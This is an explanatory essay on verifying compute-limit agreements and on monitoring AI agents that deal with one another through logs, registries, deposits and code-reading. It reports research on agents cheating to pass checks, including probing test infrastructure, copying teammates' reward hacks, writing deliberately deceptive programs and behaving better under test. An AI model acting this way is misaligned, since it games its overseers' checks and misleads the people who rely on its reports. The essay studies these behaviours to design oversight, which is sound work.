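Workload verification means checking that chips did the tasks their owner declared. One method is to repeat some of those tasks and compare the results. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes how this could work even if the two sides barely trust each other.

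Suppose a company says a rack of chips spent the day answering customers with an approved model. Devices on the network cables capture evidence of what went in and out. The company keeps the full records but gives the inspector a cryptographic fingerprint of them, so that it can't alter them later without the inspector noticing. The inspector picks a random part of the records, and the company enters that part into a secure computer that both sides have checked. This computer runs the approved model on the same inputs and compares the results with the recorded outputs. It reports only whether they match, so the inspector sees neither the model nor the customers' messages.

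The sampling arithmetic is the same as for the 30 projects, but a computer can check far more cases. If 1% of the declared answers are false, 300 checks have a 95% chance of including at least one false answer. If 0.1% are false, it takes 3,000 checks to have the same chance, whether the company produced a million answers or a billion.

The comparison is complicated slightly by the fact that a model can give slightly different outputs for the same input. The *AViD Workshop 2026* summary explains that adding the same numbers in a different order can change a GPU's result. The checking program therefore has to distinguish these harmless differences from differences caused by false records. At the workshop, Roy Rinberg, then of Harvard, presented a prototype that deals with this problem.

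Recomputation can confirm that the declared work is genuine, but not that the chips did nothing else. For that, Scher and Thiergart describe *compute accounting*, in which the company shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. In two weeks, 10,000 chips provide 3.36 million chip-hours. If verified work covers 90% of them, the inspector still has to account for 336,000. Idle time is particularly hard to verify because it leaves no output to recompute. In Dean and Larsen's slowdown example, 7% of compute is idle, more than a third of the share used for capabilities research. A power meter could help, since idle chips use much less electricity.

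A cryptographic proof could remove the need to run the model again. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system that lets a company commit to a particular model and later prove that this model produced a given answer. The proof is *zero-knowledge*, meaning the checker learns nothing about the model's internal values. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development.

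Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that proving an answer this way takes about 72 times as much GPU time as producing it, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested. Proving every answer is therefore impractical for now, but proving a sample may be feasible. One H100 chip can prove about 110 tokens (word fragments) a second, so it could prove 3,000 answers of 1,024 tokens each in under eight hours. Checking each proof takes about 17 seconds, or about 14 hours for all 3,000. The tests used Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters, so the computation needed for the largest current models could be very different.

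FlashProve gives a mathematical proof that its protocol is sound, but it does not guarantee that the program matches the protocol exactly, so someone still has to check that by hand. Even a perfect proof would cover only the answers that a company declared, so it would not replace compute accounting.

### Should verification start with inference?

Verification is more advanced for *inference*, the use of a finished model to produce answers, than for training, which changes the model. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang note that rules about the amount of compute used in training still depend on companies' own reports, because no technical method for verifying training exists.

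There is also a commercial reason to begin with inference. Customers want to know that they are getting the model they paid for, and developers want to know that nobody has tampered with it. Companies may therefore build these tools even if there is no agreement to slow down.

Verified inference could also make a pause much cheaper. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, argues that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better verification tools would let the data centres reopen to serve customers. In the running example, this would raise the payoff from mutual restraint and so π, the gain from cooperation. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a simple rule of this kind, under which companies would temporarily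 have to use all their compute for inference.

In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) does not dispute that the tools are useful, but warns against putting most technical and political effort into them. Inference-only verification suits a complete pause on training. Verified training would let some training continue within agreed limits, but it is harder to achieve. If only inference-only verification exists when governments start to negotiate, they may have to choose between stopping all training and having no agreement they can check. That would rule out a partial slowdown, which might be easier to sustain than a full pause.

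The distinction between inference and training is also less clear than it sounds. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task, and the developer then trains it on the successful ones. Producing the attempts is inference, and Dean and Larsen classify it that way in their logs. An inspector who recomputed the attempts would confirm that an approved model had produced them, but would not learn what the company planned to do with them. Inference by AI agents that write code or design experiments can also speed up research without changing any model directly.

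These are good reasons to combine verified inference with records of what each output is for, which Dean and Larsen's logs would provide. They are weaker reasons to delay work on verifying inference, because a system for verifying training would need many of the same parts, including secure records, trusted computers and a reliable count of chips.

No country or company has yet shown that any of this works at the scale of a frontier data centre. In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the methods they studied would need years of research. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concludes that nobody has yet shown whether governments could set up inference verification quickly. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes two pilots under way in mid-2026. Amodo, an engineering firm, is building a recomputation system on a rack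 of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes the results, including the failures. The second pilot may be more informative, because success with cooperative operators is little evidence that a method would work on dishonest ones.

Harack (2025) argues in *Verification for International AI Governance* that investing in verification now can shape which agreements are politically possible later. The theory of repeated games supports this, since faster and clearer evidence makes more agreements sustainable.

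### Evaluators inside the companies

While this technology is being developed, people could do much of the monitoring. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) reports that Amodei repeated his call for a slowdown at a September conference. Embedded evaluators have roughly the same access as employees. They can inspect a suspicious job while it runs, read the code, question the people responsible, and compare the company's logs with power readings and chip counts.

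This could shorten detection in two ways. If evaluators could investigate each project properly, and so recognised half of the false descriptions instead of one in ten, the average time to expose the 5% breach would fall from 100 days to 26 with the same fortnightly samples. If they instead drew 30 projects from each day's log, the average would fall to about a week even if they still recognised only one in ten, but they would have to review 14 times as many projects.

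Evaluators shorten the overall delay only if they can report breaches. An agreement could require them to notify a named authority as soon as they find one, without needing the company's permission, while letting the company keep its technical secrets out of the notice. Evaluators would know which company was responsible and could investigate before reporting, so they would have little reason to hold their findings for a pooled report. The other parties would still need time to respond.

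AI Frontiers proposes extending this approach to the United States and China. Under its plan for "whole-lab inspection", each country's inspectors would work inside the other's leading AI companies. They could read internal messages, code and records of compute use, but not change anything. Companies already collect most of this information, so the plan needs no new technology. Inspectors could use AI systems to search the information for signs of a violation. Scher and Thiergart similarly find that greater access can often substitute for missing technology.

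One objection is that such inspectors would see almost everything a rival might want to steal, which is an extreme form of the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control. AI Frontiers argues in reply that AI companies already leak so much, through staff who change jobs, spies and cyberattacks, that inspections would not expose much more. If so, inspections are less risky than they appear, but cheating is also less rewarding, because a violator's discoveries would soon reach its rivals. If not, neither government is likely to accept the plan, and confidential methods such as recomputation would be worth the years of development they need, because they could reveal a breach without giving away the model.

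## Monitoring AI agents that deal with one another

Inspectors can work inside a handful of AI companies, but they cannot watch every software agent that buys, sells or negotiates for its owner. Two such agents may deal with each other only once, and an auditor may not check that deal until each has made thousands more. The threat of a later penalty can still deter cheating, but only if someone can still be held responsible when the audit happens.

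### Who has something to lose?

A penalty deters a player only if the player still exists when the evidence arrives, remembers enough to connect the penalty with the breach, and wants to avoid the penalty. A software agent may meet none of these conditions. The company that deploys it can delete it after one job or start it each time with an empty memory. If the company retrains the model, the penalty falls on a system that may behave differently from the one that committed the breach.

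The operator is the real player if it keeps the profit from cheating, pays the penalty, and can change how its agents behave. An agent that exists for a second has a discount factor of zero, but its operator may expect to be in business for years. Replacing agents every thousand trades would ruin deterrence if the penalty fell on the agent, but it makes no difference if the penalty falls on the operator.

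However, operators don't choose everything their agents do. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. How often this happens depends heavily on the model. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Across 25 scenarios, the rates for 20 models ranged from 0.8% to 62.8% of runs. The highest figure, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, appears in a French news report on the results, *Google Gemini 3.8 Flash triche dans les tâches quotidiennes*.

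These tests did not involve betraying another agent, so the rates may not carry over to deals. If they do, a partner that discovers a breach must decide whether the operator intended it. If a dishonest operator's agents cheat every time and an honest operator's agents cheat at the rates below, the likelihood ratio in favour of dishonesty after a discovered breach is one divided by the rate. The last column applies the earlier formula for symmetric punishment, under which cooperation is worth at most 2, and ignores the harm from accidental breaches.

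| Model | Runs with cheating | Likelihood ratio | Value of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 125 | 1.98 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 12.5 | 1.83 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 5.4 | 1.54 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 1.6 | 0 |

With the last model, a discovered breach is such weak evidence of the operator's intentions that the threat of mutual defection can't sustain cooperation at all. An agreement could avoid this problem by holding operators responsible for every breach, intended or not, which would give them a reason to choose models that rarely cheat.

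Threatening the models themselves has had mixed results. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 frontier models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. The strictest prompt listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more under it, and some cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the test's infrastructure. The prompt also made the rules clearer, so the threat may not have caused the drop. The UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its own capability evaluations (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). It therefore seems safer to rely on penalties for operators and to assume that some cheating will continue whatever the penalty.

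### Keeping late evidence usable

Suppose agent A buys a dataset from agent B on Monday, and on Friday an auditor finds that B made up half of it. To act on this, the auditor has to establish who B was and what B had promised. Digital signatures and a simple log can preserve that information:

1. Each agent has a lasting identifier and a secret key. It signs its messages with the key, and anyone can check the signature.
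2. Both agents sign a dated receipt that states the terms of the deal.
3. Each adds the receipt to its log, along with a fingerprint of the previous entry. Changing Monday's entry would therefore change every later fingerprint.
4. Each operator regularly publishes its latest fingerprint somewhere it can't remove it.

By Friday, B's operator can't deny the deal or rewrite its terms without others noticing. If the operator deletes its log, A still has the signed receipt. The date also lets the auditor match the finding to the right deal, even if B has completed thousands since.

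A log like this proves what the agents agreed to, but not whether the data were real, so somebody still has to check the data. It also misses any deal that both agents keep out of their logs.

An agent's identifier has to refer to more than a name. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends that it link the operator, the model or software version, the agent's authority to spend money, its permitted tasks and evidence of its past behaviour. A model's old record may be a poor guide to its behaviour after an update, which is a reason to start a new record for each version. But if an update also cleared the operator's record, any operator could escape a bad reputation by releasing a new version. A sensible registry would therefore predict behaviour from the version's record and impose penalties on the operator.

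### What a record should leave out

A shared record lets agents punish an agent they have never met. Whether this sustains cooperation depends on what the record reveals about each past deal. *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2018) studies a very large population whose members meet new partners at random and play a prisoner's dilemma. Before playing, each member sees a few deals from any point in its partner's history. The players are as patient as they need to be, so old evidence is worth as much as new.

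Heller and Mohlin consider populations in which some players follow fixed habits whatever the payoffs, a fair description of AI models that cheat at a steady rate. They show that even a tiny share of such players makes earlier schemes for cooperation among strangers fail, including those in which every player is indifferent between cooperating and defecting, such as the switching strategies for private signals.

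The results depend on the payoffs. In the running example, defecting gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector, and the victim of a lone defection loses 3. The table applies when players see at least two past deals.

| What the record shows about each deal | When it can sustain full cooperation | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| The partner's action | Defecting gains more against a defector than against a cooperator | No |
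| Whether both sides cooperated | A lone defector gains less than half of what its victim loses | No |
| Both sides' actions | The same condition | No |
| The partner's action, but only if the other side cooperated | In any prisoner's dilemma | Yes |

A record of only the partner's actions fails to sustain cooperation because it makes a bad reputation advantageous. Defecting has the same effect on an agent's record whoever the victim is, but it gains the agent more against a partner that is likely to cooperate. An agent that sometimes defects therefore gains most by defecting against partners with clean records. As a result, agents that always defect are treated better than agents that cooperate.

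If the record shows only that a deal went wrong, the victim gets the same mark as the defector. A lone defector gains 2 and loses 3 each time a future partner retaliates, so to deter it, the mark must lead to at least two thirds of a retaliation on average. Because both agents are marked, one breach then leads to at least four thirds of a retaliation in total. Each retaliation is another failed deal, so defections multiply until almost everyone defects.

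Showing both sides' actions doesn't solve the problem. To deter breaches in the running example, agents would have to retaliate so often that most of those recorded as defecting against a cooperator would be ordinary agents who had been punishing somebody. Partners would then treat an agent that had defected against another defector as more likely to defect again than one that had defected against a cooperator. That would remove the incentives that cooperation depends on.

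The last kind of record omits what an agent did whenever its partner defected. Agents can then punish a cheat without damaging their own reputations, and cooperation is stable whatever the exact payoffs. A registry of AI agents could copy this rule by recording a breach only if the other side had kept its part of the deal. Somebody would need to settle disputes about whether it had, and the signed receipts would help. Even a perfect registry would not guarantee cooperation, because it is still an equilibrium for every agent to always defect.

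Monitors also have a reason to hide how a breach worked, since other agents may copy it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty, 33% of agents cheated to pass an automated check. After seeing a teammate's cheat that had passed, 94% did. Labelling the cheat as rejected helped little, since most agents copied it anyway. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

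These agents were teammates, not trading partners, and a registry that fined their operators might have had more effect than a label. But the results suggest that a registry should publish who broke an agreement and when, and give the details only to auditors.

### Cheap names and false reviews

A bad reputation harms an agent no more than having to get a new name and build up the same trust again. If names are free and partners trust newcomers fully, a bad record can't deter anyone. Newcomers must therefore accept worse terms for a while, or put up money.

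Registries already in use show how serious this problem can be. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed a standard for recording agents on Ethereum, a public blockchain that no single company controls. The standard has three registries, for agents' identities, feedback from their clients, and independent checks of their work. The first two went live in January 2026.

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every entry on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. By then operators had registered more than 170,000 agents, most of them placeholders. Depending on the blockchain, only 3% to 15% had a valid registration file that listed at least one service.

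The feedback was even less useful. The researchers flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers as probable *Sybils*, accounts that work together while pretending to be independent. Removing those reviewers' feedback would leave 16% of rated agents on Ethereum with no valid feedback, and 78% and 87% on the two other blockchains. Creating or destroying a reputation typically cost between a quarter of a cent and about six cents. The standard allows reviewers to attach proof that they paid for the service but does not require it. Requiring proof would make false reviews more expensive, although an operator could still pay itself.

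An ERC-8004 identity is also transferable (*Web3 x AI Agents*, 2025). Operators have a reason to protect an identity's reputation if they can sell the identity later, but a buyer may want it only for one profitable fraud. If the registry showed every change of owner prominently, partners could treat the buyer as a newcomer.

### How large a deposit is enough?

A deposit can deter even an agent that nobody will ever meet again. Suppose an operator locks up an amount B before its agent makes a deal. If the agent cheats, it gains g at once. With probability q, an auditor finds out K periods later, and the operator loses the deposit. That loss is worth δ^K × B today and happens with probability q, so cheating doesn't pay if qδ^K × B ≥ g, or

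**B ≥ g/(q × δ^K).**

With g = 2, q = 0.8, δ = 0.9 and K = 5, the deposit must be at least 2/(0.8 × 0.59), or about 4.2, which is a little more than twice the gain from cheating.

That amount deters only a single breach. An agent that cheats in every period until an auditor catches it gains a discounted total of about 9.6, but can lose the deposit only once. Deterring this requires a deposit of about 17. The operator could instead lock up a separate 4.2 for each deal until the auditor has checked it, but six deposits, totalling about 25, would then be outstanding at any time.

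Unlike a reputation, a deposit remains at risk after the agent stops trading. Suppose δ is 0.9 because the operator discounts money by 1% per period and there is a 9% chance that its agent stops trading. Only the 1% matters for the deposit, so the amount needed for one deal falls from 4.2 to 2.6.

Locking up a deposit that earns no interest costs an honest operator B × (1 − δ^K) per deal. If the operator discounts money by 10% per period, this cost is 1.7, most of the 2 per period that cooperation is worth. At 1%, it is 0.13. If the deposit earns interest at the operator's discount rate, locking it up costs nothing and the required deposit is g/q, or 2.5, however late the evidence arrives.

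False alarms add a second cost. If an honest operator loses its deposit with probability f, the difference between cheating and honesty is smaller, and the deposit must be at least g/[(q − f) × δ^K]. An honest operator then expects to lose

**g × f/(q − f) = g/(l − 1)**

per deal, where l is the likelihood ratio q/f. This is the same amount that false alarms cost under symmetric punishment. When f is 5%, the deposit rises to 4.5 and the expected loss is 0.13. With the failure signal from earlier, which appears 30% of the time after a breach and 10% of the time otherwise, the deposit rises to 17 and the expected loss to 1.

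If a lost deposit goes to the other side of the deal, the two operators together lose nothing, and each gains from false alarms as often as it loses. But the other side then has a reason to invent complaints. Giving the money to a third party would remove that reason, but only if the third party doesn't judge the complaints.

Deposits also affect which models operators choose. Suppose an operator has a deposit of 10 at stake in each deal. Each time its agent cheats, the operator gains 2 and expects to lose 4.7. Replacing a model that cheats in 8% of deals with one that cheats in 0.8% would save the operator about 0.2 per deal.

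A developer writing in the *ERC-8004* discussion thread describes a working system of this kind, called AgentChain, for computing tasks. The client pays into escrow, and the worker locks up collateral and returns a result. Anyone can then challenge the result for a limited time. In a dispute, the two sides narrow down where their calculations differ, which takes 11 rounds for a task with four billion steps. The system then checks the single disputed step, and the loser forfeits its deposit to the winner.

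This works because a computer can settle exactly who was right. Whether an agent misled its partner in a negotiation is harder to establish, so q would be lower, f higher and the deposit larger. Evidence is useless if it arrives after the challenge period ends, but a longer period locks up the deposit for longer.

### Programs that read each other before acting

Agents would not have to wait for evidence of each other's behaviour if each could check in advance what the other was going to do. Moshe Tennenholtz formalised this idea in 2004. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs in which neither player would gain by switching to a different program while the other's stayed the same.

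The simplest cooperative example is a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, each gets 3. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1. This works in a single meeting between strangers, without patience, a reputation or a deposit. But even an extra space in one program would prevent cooperation.

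Caspar Oesterheld proposed a more robust program in 2019. With a small probability ε, it cooperates. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies the other program's move. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on. Each step has a probability ε of ending the chain with cooperation, which is then copied at every earlier step. At ε = 0.05, the chain has 20 steps on average.

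The two programs need not look alike, because each responds only to what the other does. In the running example, a player gains 2 each time it defects and loses 3 each time the other program defects. If the player slightly raises its chance of defecting, the other program's chance rises by 1 − ε times as much. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if 3(1 − ε) ≥ 2, that is, if ε is at most one third.

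Other programs cooperate only if they can prove that the opponent will cooperate with them. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes one that searches for a proof up to a given length. Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell showed in 2022 that two copies of this program cooperate with each other if the length limit is high enough, although this looks circular because each can cooperate only after proving that the other will.

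In practice, analysing unfamiliar code has been difficult. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. Reading the code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it, and a later tournament instead let programs simulate their opponents safely.

### Language models as readers of code

Language models are much better at this. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time. It was still right 84% of the time after the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings, so it was not just recognising famous strategies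 by name.

An accuracy of 88% would be more than enough to deter cheating in the running example. Suppose honest programs judge others correctly at that rate and cooperate only with those they judge to be cooperative. An honest program then averages 2.87 against another honest program, while a program that always defects averages 1.48 against an honest one. The honest program scores higher as long as the accuracy is above about 63%. But this assumes that dishonest programs are no harder to judge than others, and the strategies in the test were not designed to deceive a reader.

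Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs that played each other for the running example's payoffs. Each program played ten rounds. Each copy then saw its opponent's code and the results, and wrote a new program, for ten generations. The researchers told some agents to use deception where it helped. Only these agents often wrote code mainly to mislead, and they did not do substantially better than their opponents.

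The programs relied on reading the opponent's code most in the first generation. After that, they increasingly responded to the opponent's past moves. In the prisoner's dilemma they also became simpler, often resembling tit for tat. Reading code may therefore be most useful when agents have no shared history, which is also when reputations and repeated play help least.

The researchers then simulated a population in which the more successful types spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, either cooperative or deceptive agents could take over. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, agents that simply maximised their own payoff always took over. Transparency thus made cooperation possible but did not guarantee it.

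Agents may still benefit from knowing only part of what the other will do. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations choosing among eight programs and varied how much each could learn about its opponent. When programs needed to be 80% confident that the opponent was one they would cooperate with, mutual defection was the only possible outcome if they learned 47% of the information about its identity. At 48%, full cooperation became possible, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required more confidence needed more information, and those that required certainty needed all of it. The exact figures apply only to those eight programs, but they suggest small improvements in transparency can sometimes have a large effect.

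### Why a neural network is harder to read

The programs in these experiments have rules that can be read in their code. A line might make the program defect after two defections, for example, and a reader can work out the consequences. A neural network stores what it has learned in billions of numerical weights, and no single weight specifies when it will cheat. Its behaviour also depends on the operator's instructions, the conversation so far and the results it gets from other software. If an agent's code consists mainly of a call to a language model, reading the code therefore reveals very little about how the agent will behave.

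Program equilibrium assumes that an agent runs the program it shows. With attestation, a secure chip could support this assumption by signing fingerprints of the model, the instructions and the surrounding code, which the other agent would compare with the versions it expects. The other agent could then detect a switch to another model, but it couldn't predict from the signature what the approved model will do.

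Attestation is more useful when combined with test results. If Gray Swan's rates applied to deals, an attested GPT-6.2 Astra would have an 8% chance of cheating at least once in ten deals, while Gemini 3.8 Flash would almost certainly do so. A partner could also ask a trusted tester to run the attested agent through simulated deals, which is the closest equivalent to Oesterheld's simulation. If the agent completes 300 independent deals without cheating, the tester can be 95% confident that its cheating rate in such deals is below 1%. The operator could keep the agent's instructions secret from the partner, which matters if they include the highest price the operator would pay.

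Testing can mislead because an agent may behave better if it recognises a test, or worse in a situation the tester didn't think of. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments suggest that, for simple deals, the neural network could avoid this problem by writing a short program to handle the deal. The partner would read the program, and attestation would confirm that nothing else was making the decisions. An agent that has to negotiate in ordinary language could not so easily delegate its decisions to a short program, so its partner would still need logs and deposits.

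### What current protocols provide

Several protocols introduced since 2024 set common rules for how agents communicate. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) compares their purposes. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced, connects agents to tools. Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent find another and delegate a task to it. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) extends both protocols to payments by agents, according to *A Baseline Assessment for the Agentic Web Technology Stack* (2026).

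A2A is the protocol most relevant to deals between agents. Its first stable version appeared in March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* reports that this version supports signed *agent cards*, which state who an agent is and what it can do. But *AgentRFC* (2026) found that signing was optional and that neither A2A nor MCP required anyone to keep an audit trail.

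The table compares A2A with ERC-8004 and with *OpenA2A AIP* (2026), an individual proposal that no standards body has adopted.

| | A2A 1.0 | ERC-8004 | OpenA2A AIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In commercial use | Two of three registries live by May 2026 | Draft of August 2026 |
| Identity | Agent cards, with optional signatures | Transferable token | Persistent identifier with signed credentials |
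| Log of behaviour | Not required | Client feedback | Append-only audit log |
| Reputation | Left to applications | Scores from clients | Score based on signals that others can verify |
| Deposits and attestation | Left to applications | Specified, but not live by May 2026 | Not among its main features |

ERC-8004's third registry is meant to hold the results of independent checks. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* page lists several kinds, including repeating the work with a deposit that can be lost, mathematical proofs of what a model computed, and attestation from secure hardware. The standard recommends stronger checks for more valuable deals, so an agent ordering a pizza might rely on reviews, while one helping with a medical diagnosis would need stronger evidence. This agrees with the deposit formula, in which the deposit rises in proportion to the gain from cheating.

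Xiong and colleagues found no sign that this registry was operating on any of the three blockchains by mid-May. Operators could already combine A2A's signed cards with their own dated receipts and an escrow service, which would be enough to penalise a known operator for a breach discovered late. But each pair would have to agree on who checks the work and how long the money stays locked.
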